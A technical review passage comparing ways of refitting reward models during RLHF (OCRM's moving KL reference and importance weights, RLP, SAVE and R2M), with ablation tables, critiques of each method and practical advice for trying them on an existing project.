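Refitting the reward model every 100,000 samples gave better final policies than refitting more often, which conflicts with the theory that frequent refits should help because the reward model goes out of date with every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the critic causes this. Its estimates are poor for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset, so a run that refits every 10,000 samples never has a good critic. Weights close to 1 would produce the same pattern, because each refit would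 then disrupt training without making the reward model much more accurate.

### Moving the KL reference

An ablation on Pythia 1B, again with a single seed, separates the parts of OCRM:

| Version | Win rate | Gain over PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | – |
| PPO with the critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% | 0.4 |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% | 7.9 |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% | 9.0 |
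| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% | 12.1 |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gives 88% of the two-stage gain. The paper doesn't state whether that run had two stages or three. If it had two, the refit and the reset together added 1.1 points, and if it had three, they added 4.2.

Neither amount is clearly more than noise. Ackermann and colleagues ran the two-stage version with several values of $\eta$ and got win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% as $\eta$ rose from 0.001 to 0.03. The win rates varied by about 4 points with no pattern, which suggests that single runs vary by about that much. They didn't try $\eta = 0$, a refit with no weighting, as a control to show whether the weights have any effect.

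Refitting the reward model could help even if the weights are not useful. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons in different orders make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first would lose some of its score under the second. Refitting without weights would also test this explanation.

Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference because they expected the refitted reward model to be accurate near the current policy, but that can't explain the 7.9 points, since the ablation kept the first reward model. More likely, the original penalty limited how far the policy could move while the reward model was still giving useful scores. With their penalty weight of 0.05, a policy that has moved 20 nats from the SFT model incurs an average penalty of 1.0. Moving the reference cuts this to zero, so the policy can move further in small steps.

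Lowering the penalty weight to 0.03 throughout improved PPO's gold score, but no weight tested brought it up to OCRM's level. The penalty was tuned only for PPO, so the tuning didn't favour OCRM.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, in which continuing from the latest policy worked worst. But their penalty was 500 times weaker, so the policy could collapse before the next round began. Moving the reference is therefore safer when the penalty is strong enough to prevent collapse during each stage.

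OCRM's best evidence for the weights themselves comes from the small problem with two-dimensional actions described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten the weights there, and the refitted reward models became accurate near the current policy. After three stages, the policy was close to the best possible. The ratios stay small enough to use with two numbers per action instead of a hundred tokens per pair.

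### Labels from agreement between responses

Reward learning on policy (RLP) refits the reward model on new responses without any human judgement of them. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, first trained a reward model and a policy in the ordinary way, then had the trained policy write ten responses to each prompt. Their more successful version, RLP-SPG, turns these into comparisons as follows:

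1. A smaller language model groups responses that imply each other, so that each group has one meaning.
2. If the largest group contains fewer than five of the ten responses, the program skips the prompt.
3. Otherwise, it takes the response with the highest reward score in the largest group as the preferred one, and a random response from any other group as the rejected one.
4. The reward model retrains on these pairs together with the original 10,000 comparisons, and a new policy trains against it from the SFT model.

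The other version, RLP-UML, trains the reward model to represent two responses to the same prompt similarly, without making any labels. This should make the reward model less sensitive to superficial differences.

With LLaMA-7B, an early open model, PPO beat the reference model on 46.8% of the 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, RLP-UML on 49.1% and RLP-SPG on 50.2%. When people supplied the original comparisons and judged the results, PPO scored 55.1%, RLP-UML 56.5% and RLP-SPG 57.4%. The margin of error for a difference between two scores is up to about 5 points, so the gains over PPO are suggestive at best.

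Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for RLP-SPG, so they wrote their own version and got worse results. It scored 57.1% on summarisation with Pythia 1B, against 62.9% for PPO, and its three runs varied widely. It did better than PPO on the chatbot task with Pythia, but worse on both tasks with the Qwen model.

The generated labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Labelling random pairs with the old reward model gave 56%, and using the policy as the judge gave 52%. If the mistakes in the generated labels were random, about 31 of these labels would give the reward model as much information about a close preference as one reliable label. That might be acceptable, because unlabelled responses are easy to generate. Systematic mistakes would be worse, because additional labels would repeat them.

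RLP keeps the human comparisons in the training set, refits the reward model only once, and restarts the policy from the SFT model, all of which help protect it from reinforcing its own errors. Agreement between responses also helps because it doesn't come from the reward model's scores. But agreement measures what the policy usually writes, which may not be what people prefer. If training has taught the policy to give the same wrong answer seven times out of ten, RLP-SPG labels that answer as better than the three others.

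Length may be an example of this. Ordinary PPO had already made the policy's answers much longer, and the responses that RLP-SPG labelled as preferred averaged 510 characters, against 449 for the rejected ones. The threshold also keeps many open-ended prompts, where quality depends most on taste, out of the new training data. A request to explain why the sky is blue passed with a confidence of 0.6, while one to describe the life of Charles II failed with 0.1.

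### Training a reward model on its own scores

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the reward model's own scores as labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model, called the value head, which uses only the prompt to predict the average score of the policy's responses. At each training step, the policy generates 16 responses. SAVE treats those scoring above the prediction as good and those below as bad, then trains the reward model to push the two sets' scores further apart.

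A filter removes responses that score too close to the prediction. With the paper's settings, a response must score at least 1.1 points away from the prediction at the start of training. This minimum distance falls to 0.51 a quarter of the way through and to zero by the halfway point, so the filter removes nothing in the second half of training.

SAVE raised the average accuracy of an open reward model with 3 billion parameters on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. Further training on ordinary stored comparisons raised it to 76.4%. The larger gain depended partly on using GRPO, since two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave 76.8% and 76.5%. With the weaker policy, accuracy on the PPE Preference benchmark fell from 68.4% to 67.5%.

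Policies improved somewhat more. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO had a length-adjusted score of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 30.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions. Training with SAVE raised these scores to 53.3% and 33.5%. A fresh policy trained on the finished reward model scored 54.2% and 33.9%, which is some evidence that the improvement comes from the reward model and not just from that training run. The paper gives one score per setting and does not report how much scores vary between runs. SAVE took 29 hours and used 62 GB of memory per graphics card, compared with 26 hours and 50 GB for ordinary GRPO.

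SAVE cannot directly correct a wrong ranking. Suppose the reward model scores a bad answer at 8 and a good one at 4, and the value head predicts 6. The update raises the bad answer's score and lowers the good one's. Any benefit must come indirectly, when correct distinctions on easy responses carry over to harder ones. SAVE limits the damage by changing the reward model very slowly, but it keeps no human comparisons in this phase to correct it.

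Wang and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to about 69% when they replaced the value head's prediction with the actual average score of the responses. The value head is trained to predict that average, so the two versions should be nearly the same if it predicts well.

The paper's case study suggests why they differ. Two equally correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.47 and 7.72. The value head predicted 5.38, so SAVE counted both as good. But the paper presents these as the lowest and highest scores in the group, so the true average must lie between them, and the prediction was more than two points too low. In this case, that error prevented a false distinction. An accurate prediction would have led SAVE to count one answer as good and the other as bad. The filter would have removed both early in training but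 neither in the second half.

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that training the policy produces useful examples, because it moves the policy toward responses that the reward model misjudges. Their proof assumes that SAVE's loss rises when the reward model's true error rises. That assumption is the point in doubt, because a reward model that is confidently wrong can have a low loss on labels it made itself. Freezing the policy lowered final accuracy by 0.3 points in one setting and 0.8 in the other, so continuing to train the policy probably helps a little.

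### Reading the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model new training data and a new kind of input, the policy's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. In the paper's tests, responses with the same human label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the policy's later layers.

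R2M adds a small attention module that combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's summary of a response. It relies mostly on the original summary at first and gradually shifts towards the combined one. After each policy update, R2M pairs the responses it scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and trains the attention module and the final scoring layer on these comparisons. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the training takes little computation. Because the hidden states change as the policy trains, the same response can receive a different score later.

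| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval 2, LLaMA3-8B | Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, a relative of GRPO | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| RLOO, scoring layer trained on its own labels | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| RLOO with R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

The middle row shows the effect of training the reward model's scoring layer on the responses it rates best and worst, without the hidden states. On summarisation, this lowered the win rate by 8.4 points, so self-made labels can do harm. R2M, which uses the hidden states, raised it by 6.3 points. Replacing the hidden states with random noise also removed the benefit on LLaMA3-8B, giving 25.4%, so the states evidently carry useful information.

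Huang and colleagues also report that the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with the other. This is the strongest sign that R2M does more than reproduce the reward model's initial predictions, since the test labels came from outside R2M. However, the test measures accuracy on a fixed dataset, not on the current policy's responses.

Wang and colleagues tested R2M as a baseline and found much smaller gains. R2M raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 16.3% to 17.5% with Qwen2.5-3B and from 51.7% to 52.0% with Qwen3-4B. They used a different reward model and a stronger opponent, and they were promoting a competing method, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

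The frozen layers limit how far R2M can drift, and its original summary of the response always keeps some weight. But R2M still trains on its own ranking as if it were correct, so if a response scores highest because of a flaw in the reward model, the update reinforces that flaw.

R2M's extra loss may make this worse. R2M standardises the scores in each group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread, then trains the model to favour some responses more decisively. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same loss as scores of 1.000, 1.001 and 1.002, because standardising makes them identical. The loss therefore gives a meaningless difference as much weight as a large one. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors average out across many groups. That may be true, but a reward model that overrates bulleted lists makes the same error in every group.

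### Trying these methods on an existing project

Moving the KL reference is the easiest change to try, because the reward model stays as it is. The developer takes a checkpoint from before the independent judge's scores began to fall, makes it the new reference, trains for another stage, and keeps the result only if the judge scores it higher.

Before refitting with importance weights, it's worth computing the effective sample size, which takes one pass of each policy over the old comparisons. If 50,000 comparisons have an effective size of 10,000, using the weights without flattening them is reasonable. If the effective size is 30, the old data contains too little information about current behaviour for any weighting to help. To find out whether the weights help, the developer can start three runs from the same checkpoint with the same KL reference: one with the old reward model, one with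 an unweighted refit and one with a weighted refit.

Self-made labels carry more risk, so the original comparisons should stay in the training set, with a few hundred held back as a test. A fall in accuracy on the held-back comparisons would show that the reward model is losing what it learned from human labels, although these comparisons are too old to reveal new errors on current behaviour. If the project can get even 200 fresh judgements, they are more useful for testing the refitted model than for training it, because adding them to 50,000 old comparisons would hardly change the fit.
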